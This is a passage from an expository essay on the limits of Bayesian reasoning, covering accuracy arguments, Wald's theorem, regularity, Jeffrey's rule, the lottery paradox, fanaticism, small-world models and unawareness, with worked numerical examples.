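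Critics object that this condition protects coherent credences from the start, since it allows a good score to count against incoherent credences but never against coherent ones. Joyce replies that any coherent credences could be the right response to some evidence. For example, an agent that knows a lottery has three equally likely results should have a credence of 1/3 in each, so a score that favours credences of zero instead must be a bad measure of accuracy. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a prior belief about which credences fit known chances.

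The argument also counts against credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A without showing which one to change. Suppose the agent knows that A has a chance of 0.6. Its credences should then be 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A, but if A is false, these score 0.72, which is worse than the 0.52 for (0.6, 0.6). The argument is also limited to agents with numerical credences, so it doesn't apply to Keynes's walker, who has no number for rain.

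### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied rules that specify an agent's action for each observation it might make. One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, every admissible rule maximizes expected utility for some prior. With finitely many states, this holds whenever the agent may choose among rules at random.

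The barometer that falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones gives the owner of the umbrella four rules. Their expected utilities in each kind of weather are:

| Rule | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 6 | 8 |
| Take it only if the barometer falls | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Take it only if the barometer is steady | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella only when the barometer is steady is worse in both kinds of weather than doing the opposite. The other three rules are admissible, and each is best for some prior. Always taking the umbrella is best if the prior probability of rain is above 4/7 (about 0.57). Never taking it is best if that probability is below 1/13 (about 0.08), and following the barometer is best in between.

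Wald's premises do not mention belief, yet an agent that avoids dominated rules will act like a Bayesian. But the agent need not believe the prior that the theorem supplies. Someone may follow the barometer because her grandmother did, and her choices will fit every prior between 0.08 and 0.57. Someone else may always take the umbrella because 6 is the best of the worst cases. He acts as if rain were more likely than not, but he may have no opinion about how likely it is.

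A Bayesian can reply that an agent should treat the many decisions that depend on the same weather as one big decision. If the utilities of these decisions add up, the theorem requires one prior that fits all of them. But the cautious man can meet this requirement by choosing the option with the best worst case in the big decision. The prior that fits his choices may then change whenever he adds another bet, though a genuine belief about the weather would not change for that reason.

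### Coherent delusions and unfounded numbers

Gilboa and colleagues argue that satisfying Savage's postulates is neither sufficient nor necessary for having rational beliefs. To show that it is not sufficient, they describe a deluded graduate student who may satisfy every postulate. He is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world, and when he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognize his ideas.

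Some Bayesians would say that the student's mistake was to be certain he was gifted, since they require a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in anything that could be true or false. Suppose he allowed one chance in a million that he was ordinary, and thought an ordinary student ten times as likely as a gifted one to fail each exam. Six failures would bring him to about even odds. But he could also start out believing that exam results were unrelated to talent, and then no number of failures would change his mind. Subjective Bayesians have to call this coherent. Objective Bayesians agree with Gilboa and colleagues that rational belief requires more than coherence.

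The other half of the claim, that a rational agent need not satisfy the postulates, is more controversial. Gilboa and colleagues compare your own coin, which you have tossed 1,000 times and got 500 heads, with a coin a stranger hands you. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for heads for both coins, but only the probability for your own coin is based on evidence. They hold that a Bayesian cannot express this difference.

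A Bayesian can express much of the difference between what you know about the two coins, because probabilities that are equal now can respond very differently to evidence. If every possible bias was equally probable at the outset, one head raises the probability of heads on the stranger's next toss from 1/2 to 2/3, while one more head on your own coin raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.5005. Gilboa and colleagues reply to such arguments that the larger model needs a prior too. Nothing you know about the stranger's coin supports treating every bias as equally probable, and you must still be indifferent between single bets on the two coins.

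The problem is worse where there is no symmetry. They argue that a Martian's ignorance of wars on Earth does not make a 50% credence in war rational. Gilboa's own example is a poster for a talk on "Arbodytes and Cyclophines", two words he made up. Someone who doesn't know what they mean might assign a probability of one half to the claim that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines. By the same reasoning, she should assign one half to the claim that none are, which leaves no probability for the possibility that only some are.

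Gilboa and colleagues criticize only Bayesianism as economists understand it, in which a state specifies everything that could matter, including how the agent gets its information. Any experience that might guide the choice of a prior is then already part of the state, so the agent must have had its prior before the experience. They do not object to a statistician who assigns probabilities in a limited problem after seeing many like it. In their view, evolution does not explain where the agent's prior comes from either. It may well have prepared people to judge whether meat is rotten, but it had no opportunity to prepare them for global warming.

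Bayesians accused of choosing probabilities arbitrarily can reply that ranges of probabilities have the same problem. An agent that uses a range has to decide where it ends, and the evidence seldom settles that. Gilboa accepts that the Bayesian approach has more elegant axioms but requires more arbitrary choices than the alternatives, and he thinks people may reasonably differ about which drawback they would rather accept.

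### Models that are only roughly true

The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejects an assumption that all five arguments make, that beliefs concern propositions that are either true or false. Cox's theorem, for example, depends on this assumption. Terenin and Draper cite the philosopher Mark Colyvan's observation that the theorem can fail in a logic where a proposition may be neither true nor false.

Ngo holds that people do most of their serious thinking with models, and that a model can be nearly true. The claim that the Earth is a sphere is roughly true, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. Scientific theories raise the same problem. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so a physicist's credence that it is exactly true should be close to zero, as should her credence in Newton's mechanics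 and in Aristotle's. Those three credences do not reflect how much closer general relativity is to the truth than Aristotle's mechanics.

The natural Bayesian reply is to make the claim more specific. "Newton's laws predict the position of Mars next year to within a thousand kilometres" is either true or false, and a physicist can have a credence in it. Ngo answers that the speaker often has no exact claim in mind. A friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have considered whether people who had engineered themselves into another species would count. A Bayesian can treat the intended meaning as another unknown and spread credence over the possible readings, even if nothing could ever settle which is right. This works well enough once someone has listed the readings, but probability theory provides no method for listing them. Ngo admits that he cannot define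 degrees of truth, so he has no alternative calculus to offer.

His earlier essay *Against strong bayesianism* argues against using the ideal Bayesian as a guide to reasoning. Such a reasoner would have to consider every way the universe could be, which Ngo regards as a different activity from thinking, however much computation it would take. In the essay's imaginary dialogue, Alice proposes to become more like the ideal by ignoring old evidence, calculating her credences to as many digits as possible, and no longer making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian can update afterwards. Her Bayesian friend has to talk her out of each idea by appealing to common sense.

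One reader replied by comparing the ideal to the Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine with maximum efficiency. Good engine designers know the equations of thermodynamics, even though the equations alone don't improve an engine. The comparison is a fair defence of the ideal as a standard, but it doesn't show Alice what to do. Ngo gives Bayesianism a smaller role. He thinks it is right for problems where someone has already worked out all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is completely true.

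## What follows if nothing is certain

Bayes' rule cannot change a credence of 0 or 1. The rule multiplies the old credence by some factor, so a credence of 0 stays at 0. An agent that is certain of a hypothesis has a credence of 0 in its negation, so the agent stays certain. This is why failed exams never made the deluded student doubt his talent.

Conditionalization creates certainties that it cannot later revise. Someone who conditionalizes on "the barometer was steady" gives that proposition a credence of 1. If she later learns that she misread the barometer, she cannot lower that credence by conditionalizing again.

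### Keeping every possibility open

*Regularity* is the requirement that an agent give a credence above 0 to everything that is logically possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended much the same and called it *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Kemeny and Abner Shimony with a betting argument for regularity. An agent with a credence of 0 in snow would give away a ticket that pays out if it snows, and so accept a possible loss with no possible gain. This is a milder fault than accepting a certain loss, and someone who believes that snow is impossible will not see it as a fault.

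Regularity becomes problematic when there are too many possibilities. Suppose an agent has no idea how biased a coin is and spreads its credence evenly over every bias from 0 to 1. Its credence that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2, the length of the interval. "The coin is exactly fair" corresponds to an interval of length zero, so its credence is 0, although the agent seems coherent. An uneven spread would still give some biases a credence of 0. At most ten rival possibilities can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so all those with a positive credence fit on one numbered list. There are too many points between 0 and 1 to fit on any such list.

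A statistician who thinks a coin might be exactly fair can reserve some credence for that possibility. If she puts 0.01 on "exactly fair" and spreads the other 0.99 evenly over the possible chances of heads, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses will raise the 0.01 to about 0.20. But she has to choose in advance which exact values get their own credence, and almost all possible values will still have a credence of 0.

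Some defenders of regularity give the remaining points *infinitesimal* credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that even an infinitesimal can be too large. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and $x$ is the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, so $x$ is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair tosses, so that probability should be $x$ too. Then $x = x/2$, so $x$ must be zero.

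One can object that the two series differ, because one contains the other plus an extra toss. Williamson therefore added a second coin, first tossed at the same moment as the original coin's second toss. Its series is just like the whole original series, only a second later, and it also matches the original series from its second toss onward, toss for toss. A defender of infinitesimals has to say that the second coin's series differs in probability from one of these two, and it is hard to see what the difference could be.

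All these cases require infinitely many possibilities, and an agent with a finite list can still satisfy regularity. But conditionalizing on $E$ still lowers its credence in not-$E$ to 0. An agent that wants to keep every possibility open needs a way of learning that does not make it certain of anything.

### Learning from uncertain evidence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Bogen (2013), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, credits Richard Jeffrey with showing how to do what Lewis thought impossible. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* describes someone about to play a recording of Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks them about equally likely. When she hears the voice, she becomes 90% confident that it is Gielgud's. Something in the sound justified the change,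 but she could not put it into a sentence, or recognize the right sentence if someone else offered it, so she has nothing to conditionalize on. People recognize handwriting and the taste of familiar foods in the same way.

In Jeffrey's best-known example, an agent inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. The cloth may be green, blue or violet, and the colour affects the chance of selling it the next day.

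| | Green | Blue | Violet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before looking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Credence after looking | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Credence in a sale, given the colour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The agent's credence in a sale is the average of the bottom row, weighted by its credences in the colours. Looking at the cloth changes the weights:

$$\text{before: } 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

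$$\text{after: } 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.42$$

In general, let $P$ be the old credences, $Q$ the new ones, and $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ the possibilities that the experience bears on directly, exactly one of which is true. Jeffrey's rule is

$$Q(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid E_i)\,Q(E_i)$$

If the candle had made the agent certain that the cloth was green, the rule would give 0.4, as conditionalization does. The rule also preserves ratios within each possibility. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) works through a case from Halpern in which an agent has credences of 0.2 each that an object is red, blue or green, and 0.4 that it is yellow. After a glimpse, the agent is 0.7 confident that the object is green or blue. Green and blue then get 0.35 each, yellow gets 0.2 and red gets 0.1, so yellow is still twice as probable as red.

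### When Jeffrey's rule applies

Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the experience leaves the credences in $H$ given each $E_i$ unchanged, a condition called *rigidity*. Any coherent new credences satisfy $Q(H) = \sum_i Q(H \mid E_i)\,Q(E_i)$, and rigidity lets the agent use the old conditional credences in place of the new ones. If the candle also showed that the cloth was frayed, a sale would become less likely whatever the colour, and the rule would give the wrong answer. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009) find that the aim of having accurate credences supports the rule only if one assumes rigidity from the start.

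The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg thinks that rigidity prevents you from doubting an observation when you later learn that the conditions were misleading. Suppose you see a jelly bean that looks red and become 0.9 confident that it is red. Then you learn that the lamp gives red light, so your confidence should drop. Before you looked, the lamp and the bean were unrelated, so your credence that the lamp was red was the same whether or not the bean was red. Rigidity keeps both of those conditional credences fixed when you look. They are therefore still equal afterward, which means that learning about the lamp cannot change your credence that the bean is red.

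*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) replies that Weisberg has assumed, without good reason, that the update is rigid with respect to whether the bean is red. The agent could use finer possibilities, such as "red bean, white lamp" and "white bean, red lamp". *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* accepts this solution and concludes that the usual examples are misleading, because someone who sees a tablecloth in dim light should not apply the rule to colours alone. Jeffrey observed that rigidity always holds if the possibilities are fine enough, but the agent is then choosing all its credences afresh, so the rule saves it no work. In *The Art of Learning*, Konek proposes a different rule, partly because later discoveries so often undercut what an experience seemed to support.

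The order in which an agent learns things can also matter. In the earlier table, the agent has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.38 in a falling barometer. Suppose a faint patter on the roof moves the credence in rain to 0.5, and a glance at the barometer in a dark hall sets the credence in a fall to 0.5. If the agent hears the patter first, the credence in a fall also rises to 0.5, so the glance changes nothing and both credences end at 0.5. If the agent glances at the barometer first, the patter then raises the credence in a fall from 0.5 to about 0.58, while the credence in rain still ends at 0.5.

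This need not be a defect, because the two glances were not equally informative. One raised the credence in a fall from 0.38 to 0.5, and the other left it unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method describes an experience by how strongly it favours one possibility over another. If the patter multiplies the odds of rain by 7/3 and the glance multiplies the odds of a fall by about 1.63, the agent ends with credences of 0.57 in rain and 0.62 in a fall, whichever experience comes first. *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) analyses the two methods in a common framework. In practice, Jeffrey's rule requires the agent to supply a final credence, while Pearl's method requires a strength of evidence.

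An agent that satisfies rigidity but breaks Jeffrey's rule is open to a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, acknowledges this argument but describes sequences of uncertain observations, none of them misleading, in which following the rule is foreseeably unsafe. So even if the rule protects an agent from such bets, it may not lead the agent towards the truth.

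### Radical probabilism

Jeffrey made his rule the basis of a general view called *radical probabilism*. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, the view holds that learning has no ideal, unbiased starting point and that a change of belief can be justified without new certainties. Jeffrey's essay *Probable knowledge* argues that the concept of belief should fill the role that philosophers usually give to knowledge.

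This fits the Gielgud case well, but it provides no rule for setting the new credences. Jeffrey's formula takes the 0.7 for green as given, so it gives no grounds for criticizing an agent who looked at the same cloth and came away with 0.2. The complaint that Bayesians choose their priors arbitrarily therefore applies again at every observation. Jeffrey could answer that a practised observer is often reliable even when unable to explain how they judge. That is true, but it is an empirical fact that one would have to establish separately for each kind of judgment.

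Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2021), in *Coherently updating degrees of belief*, recommend the approach for forensic science, where they say most writing on probability ignores uncertain evidence. They also describe how people normally avoid the problem by making assumptions. For example, someone who evaluates a DNA test may assume that the laboratory did the analysis correctly and that nobody tampered with the sample. She can instead treat these assumptions as further evidence to weigh, but she cannot weigh every assumption at once, so she has to take some for granted.

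### Certainty that can be withdrawn

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended taking things for granted. He held that what an agent takes for granted determines which possibilities are serious, and that the agent divides its credence only among those. A chemist who has read 20 degrees on a thermometer gives no weight to other readings while she works out what follows. She is certain of the reading, but she may later have good reason to give it up.

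Levi distinguished *expansion*, in which an agent adds to what it takes for granted, from *contraction*, in which it gives something up. Conditionalization describes how credences change under expansion. If the chemist discovers that the thermometer was broken, she contracts by withdrawing the reading and returning to the credences that the rest of her information supports. A credence of 1 is permanent only if conditionalization is the agent's only way to change its mind.

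Contraction also needs a reason. The chemist might find that two things she takes for granted contradict each other, or she might want to give a rival theory a fair hearing. Levi did not think that the bare logical possibility of error was reason enough, and here he disagreed with defenders of regularity. (He also proposed E-admissibility, a choice rule for agents with more than one probability function.)

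The obvious objection is that a credence of 1 commits the chemist to betting her life on the reading to win a penny. A follower of Levi can reply that such an offer would be a reason to check the thermometer first. This is sensible, but it makes her certainties depend on the stakes, and she has to notice when the stakes change. A radical probabilist would have kept a small doubt about the thermometer all along, but would have to include that doubt, and countless others, in every calculation.

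### The lottery paradox

An agent that may take some things for granted needs a way to decide which. Believing everything whose credence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.99, can lead to contradiction, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The agent's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so it believes of each ticket that it will lose. If it also believes whatever follows from its beliefs taken together, it believes that no ticket will win, although it knows that one will. Any higher threshold below 1 leads to the same problem in a large enough lottery. If belief requires a credence of exactly 1, an agent that satisfies regularity can believe only logical truths.

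Kyburg avoided the contradiction by denying that someone who believes two things must also believe their conjunction. This makes beliefs hard to use, because most reasoning combines several premises. A radical probabilist can do without belief and keep a credence of 0.999 that each ticket will lose.

Levi made belief depend on the question being asked. If a question has $n$ possible answers of equal interest, his rule rejects those with a probability below $q/n$, where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's boldness. "Which ticket will win?" has 1,000 answers, each with a probability of 1/1,000, which is never below $q/1{,}000$, so the agent rejects none of them. "Will ticket 7 win?" has two answers, and the probability of "yes" is 0.001. That is below $q/2$ for all but the most timid agents, so they believe that ticket 7 will lose. Neither question produces the paradox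 by itself, but an agent that asked about each ticket in turn and combined its answers would again reach Kyburg's contradiction.

### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Rejecting certainty also affects choice. An agent that satisfies regularity cannot rule out any outcome, however fanciful. If its utilities have no upper limit, an outcome with high enough utility makes up for any improbability.

Suppose a donor values every life saved equally. A clinic would certainly save 1,000 people with her money. A promoter claims that his research would save 10¹⁸ people in the distant future, and she thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is right:

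$$EU(\text{clinic}) = 1{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{research}) = 10^{-12} \times 10^{18} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

So she should fund the research. If she lowers her credence to 10⁻¹⁶, the research is worth only 100 lives, but the promoter can raise his claim to 10²⁴. She can resist him only if her credence falls at least as fast as his claims grow. Bigger claims usually do deserve less credence, but the axioms don't require it to fall that quickly.

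Philosophers call the willingness to act on such sums *fanaticism*. *The Credence Assumption* quotes William MacAskill's worry that when people are unsure which moral theory is right, tiny credences in huge or infinite value might determine what they ought to do. The essay takes this as a reason to stop looking for a universal decision rule. People who still want such a rule have three main options.

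**Bounded utility.** The donor could hold that utility approaches a ceiling as the number of lives saved grows. If saving $n$ lives has a utility of $n/(n + 10^6)$, which is always below 1, the clinic is worth about 0.001 and the research at most 10⁻¹². The economist Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's postulates imply bounded utility, so an agent that satisfies them all is safe from the promoter. The drawback appears near the ceiling, where saving a billion people for certain is worth 0.999001 and a 99.9% chance of saving a trillion is worth 0.998999. The donor would turn down an almost certain chance of saving a thousand times as many people. A higher ceiling would only move this problem to larger numbers.

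**A probability threshold.** In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below 1/10,000 as zero, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. Under this rule, the donor can ignore the promoter. But in a lottery with 20,000 tickets, each ticket's chance of winning falls below the threshold, so an agent who applies the rule to every ticket has no outcomes left to consider. Whether a possibility counts depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes, much as in Kyburg's paradox. Small risks also accumulate. Someone who ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of death on each of 20,000 journeys has a 63% chance of dying on one of them.

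**Accepting the result.** The best case for fanaticism starts from a trade that looks obviously good. Instead of saving 1,000 people for certain, the donor can have a 99.9% chance of saving a million. Each further trade multiplies the probability by 0.999 and the number of lives by 1,000. After about 27,600 trades, her chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. If each trade is an improvement and her preferences are transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure 1,000 lives. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use this kind of argument to show that every view about tiny probabilities has an uncomfortable consequence. A donor with bounded utility has to refuse one of the trades, as she did with the trillion lives, and a donor with a probability threshold has to refuse the trade that crosses it, however many more lives it offers.

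Accepting the result means letting the least well-founded credences decide the most. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁶, yet the donor's choice depended on the difference. Expected utility may also fail to give any answer. In the *Pasadena game*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss $n$, the player wins $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and loses $2^n/n$ when $n$ is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, $1/2^n$, gives the series

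$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \ldots$$

The series adds up to about 0.69 in this order, but rearranging the terms can produce any total, and nothing in the game makes one order preferable. An agent with unbounded utilities that accepts regularity must give some credence to ending up in such a game whatever it does. None of its acts then has a definite expected utility, so the calculation no longer favours even the promoter. A ceiling on utility would prevent this, which is probably the best reason to accept its drawbacks.

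## Confidence that holds only within a limited model

An agent can give some credence to every possibility it considers and still have missed the true one. Regularity, the rule against credences of 0, doesn't prevent this, because an agent can apply it only to possibilities it has thought of. Leonard Savage knew about the problem and meant his theory only for *small worlds*, where an agent can think of everything relevant in advance.

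### Small and large worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, explains acts and states with an omelette. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth. There are two states, since the egg may be good or rotten, and three acts: you can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If you also don't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, you split each state in two, which makes four. If a spoiled omelette would leave you deciding what else to eat, you replace "break it into the bowl" with longer plans, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if it is rotten".

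You can fill any gap in the table this way, but the table soon becomes unmanageably large. Savage contrasted the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require you to choose a policy now for the rest of your life, down to the smallest detail. Savage called this utterly ridiculous, because no human being could come close to doing it. People cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He took following the second to mean confining your attention to a world so small that you can look before you leap within it. He had no criteria for choosing such a world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

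A badly chosen small world can distort probabilities as well as omit possibilities, because an agent's choices reveal its credences only if each outcome is worth the same in every state. For example, the only prizes might be tickets to indoor shows, which are worth twice as much to the agent on a wet day. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in rain will then bet as if its credence were about 0.46, and nothing inside the small world will reveal the error.

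The economist Ken Binmore thinks that Savage's restriction should have stopped economists from treating Bayesian decision theory as the only rational way to make decisions. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, he defines a large world as one where some problems cannot be dealt with until they arise. His argument depends on where priors come from. On his reading of Savage, an agent starts with gut feelings and asks what it would believe after each possible course of events. These beliefs usually conflict, so the agent revises the ones it trusts least until all of them could have come from a single prior by Bayes' rule. By then it has thought through every possible surprise in advance, and Bayes' rule only saves it from having to remember the results.

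In a large world, an agent cannot consider every possible event in advance. When something happens that it never considered, it may have good reason to rethink its earlier judgments, and it has no reason to stick to conditional credences formed without considering such an event. Binmore compares Bayesian decision theory to Euclid's geometry, which works for a triangle in a field but not for one that covers a large part of the globe.

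Binmore has also written that Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the theory outside small worlds, but Savage said this about planning one's whole life in advance, because nobody could do it. A Bayesian can agree with Savage and still hold that an agent without human limits should have a prior over everything. Binmore's better argument is that accuracy can matter more than consistency. Physicists keep using both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict, because each predicts well in its own domain.

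*The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by Savage's son Sam, is a reply to John Kay and Mervyn King's book on the failures of large economic models. Sam Savage agrees that nobody can model a large world the way one models a small one. But he argues that someone who wants to build an airliner will learn more from a paper aeroplane than from a realistic model made of plastic blocks, because the paper aeroplane flies.

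### Parallel worlds and local rules

If one small world leaves out too much, an analyst can use several. The statistician Simon French, a Bayesian, considers problems in which some uncertainty is so deep that plausible probabilities run from almost 0 to almost 1. He suggests analysing several small worlds in parallel, one for each scenario. Each scenario settles the deep uncertainties in a different way, and the analyst uses ordinary probabilities for everything else. Suppose a railway company had to choose the size of its terminal before the Channel Tunnel opened, and got these expected utilities:

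| | Cheap flights spread | Cheap flights never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Large terminal | 2 | 9 |
| Small terminal | 5 | 6 |

The company learns that its choice depends on whether flights are cheap, and how much is at stake, without anyone having to estimate how likely cheap flights are. It still doesn't know which terminal to build. Savage's postulates rank acts over all the states at once, and French concedes that adapting them to parallel worlds is not straightforward. The table also covers only scenarios that somebody thought of, and most of the tunnel's forecasters would have left out the first column.

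Sam Savage would rather link small models together. A health care provider could feed simulated epidemics from several competing models into its own model of costs, and replace any model that stopped working. He doubts that this would ever produce a model of a large world.

In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2011), the philosopher John Norton presents the view that there is no universal logic of induction, only local ones that suit particular domains. One of his examples comes from another philosopher, Rudolf Carnap. Suppose each of three objects may or may not have some property, and the eight possible combinations are equally probable. An agent that finds the property in the first two objects still has a credence of 1/2 that the third has it, so it learns nothing from experience. Carnap therefore changed the prior to favour combinations in which the objects are alike. If the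 agent gives equal credence to there being none, one, two or three objects with the property, and divides each quarter evenly among the combinations that fit, its credence for the third object rises to 3/4 after the same two observations. Norton concludes that the agent learns only because someone assumed that the objects resemble one another.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the objects. Norton points out elsewhere that if a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element are alike in this respect. We can conclude little about other waxes from a few samples of wax, because the word covers many different mixtures. A Bayesian can put these facts into the prior and use the same rule for both materials. Norton grants that this keeps a large body of conclusions consistent, which he considers the theory's most important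 virtue. But the agent has to know the facts first, and in an unfamiliar domain it may not know whether the objects are more like bismuth or wax.

### When the truth is not on the list

A small model can make an agent almost certain of something false. Suppose an agent believes that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.3 or 0.6, and gives the two even odds. The coin is in fact fair, and 100 tosses produce 50 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, or 2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. A head and a tail together therefore multiply them by 8/7, and after 50 of each the odds are

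$$\left(\tfrac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 794$$

to 1. The agent now has a credence of 0.9987 in a false hypothesis. Another 900 tosses, half of them heads, would raise the odds to about 10²⁹ to 1.

The agent is coherent and has updated correctly, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it. But it will pay 0.59 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads, and it will lose an average of 0.09 per ticket.

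The theorems that say Bayesian agents will eventually find the truth assume *realizability*, which means that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed what happens without this assumption. If the observations are independent and all come from the same source, then under fairly general conditions the agent's credence gathers on the hypothesis closest to the truth, however poor it is. The measure of distance is

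$$D = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the true probability of an observation $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability under the hypothesis. (Statisticians call $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) For the fair coin, $D$ is about 0.020 for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3. The difference of 0.067 is the average amount by which each toss raises the natural logarithm of the odds.

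If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as its probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. In 10,000 tosses, the gap between heads and tails averages about 80, and 1.5⁸⁰ is more than 100 trillion. The agent will therefore probably be almost certain of one hypothesis, although both are equally wrong. If the tossing continues long enough, it will become almost certain of the other.

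The closest hypothesis may also be the wrong one for the agent's purposes. Suppose that each day a river has a 0.5 probability of being high, 0.499 of being low, and 0.001 of being in flood. One hypothesis gets ordinary days almost exactly right but puts the chance of a flood at 0.0001. Another gets the chance of a flood right but puts high water at 0.6 and low water at 0.399. $D$ is 0.0014 for the first hypothesis and 0.020 for the second, so the agent becomes sure of the first and prepares for only a tenth as many floods as it will get.

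The agent with the coin could discover its error by calculating how improbable the tosses would be if its favourite hypothesis were true. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads lands heads 50 times or fewer in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, and 500 times or fewer in 1,000 about once in ten billion. A statistician who saw the second result would look for another model. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list, so the decision to look further has to come from outside the model. If the agent had initially given a fair coin a probability of 0.01, it would have considered that hypothesis about 15 million times as probable as 0.6 after the 1,000 tosses.

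### Possibilities nobody has thought of

An agent that suspects its list is incomplete can add "something else", which philosophers call a *catch-all* hypothesis. To update its credence in the catch-all, it needs to know how probable the evidence would be if something else were true. Suppose the agent gives the catch-all a prior of 0.1, divides the rest equally between the 0.3 and 0.6 chances of heads, and again sees 50 heads in 100 tosses. Its credence in the catch-all rises to 0.63 if "something else" means a fair coin, rises to 0.18 if it means that every number of heads from 0 to 100 was equally likely, and falls almost to 0 if it means a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads. But the agent has now thought of all these hypotheses, and "something I haven't thought of" gives no probability to 50 heads or to any other result.

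The same thing happens in science. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory implied. Nobody then could have said how likely this was under a theory of gravity that no one had yet thought of. Einstein supplied the theory in 1915.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested leaving the catch-all out and comparing only the theories people actually have. On this approach, 794 to 1 is a correct comparison between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent goes wrong only when it converts the ratio into a credence of 0.9987. This is probably the best way to read such results, but it doesn't give the agent the probabilities it needs to calculate an expected utility.

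Some economists doubt that unawareness is a separate problem. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Bryan Caplan challenged economists of the Austrian school to say what probability corresponds to not knowing that you don't know. If it is zero, he argued, people who see the event happen should conclude that they are delusional. A reader, Will Wilkinson, replied that a finite mind can represent only finitely many propositions and gives the others no probability at all, which is different from giving them zero. Another reader objected that people will bet on things they have never considered. You may never have thought about a cross between a leprechaun and a unicorn, but you would bet that there isn't one in front of you. That is true, but it helps only if someone raises the possibility. A forecaster who overlooked cheap flights would presumably have given them some probability if a colleague had mentioned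 them.

Once an agent thinks of a new possibility, it cannot conditionalize, because it had no earlier credence in that possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the agent should lower its credences in the old possibilities while keeping the ratios between them the same. Suppose a doctor is 0.6 confident that a patient has flu and 0.4 confident that the patient has a cold, and then hears about a new virus. The rule does not determine how much credence she should give the virus, but if she gives it 0.2, her credence in flu falls to 0.48 and her credence in a cold to 0.32. Karni and Vierø called their rule *reverse Bayesianism* because it reverses conditionalization, which removes possibilities and scales up the credences in the rest.

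The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that thinking of a new possibility can rightly change the ratios between the probabilities you already held. In one example, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. If your prior was 0.02 for an affair and 0.98 for mere friendship, and you gave the visit a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, the odds were about 10 to 1 in favour of an affair. If thinking of the party raises the probability of the visit given mere friendship to 0.05, the odds become about 5 to 1 against an affair.

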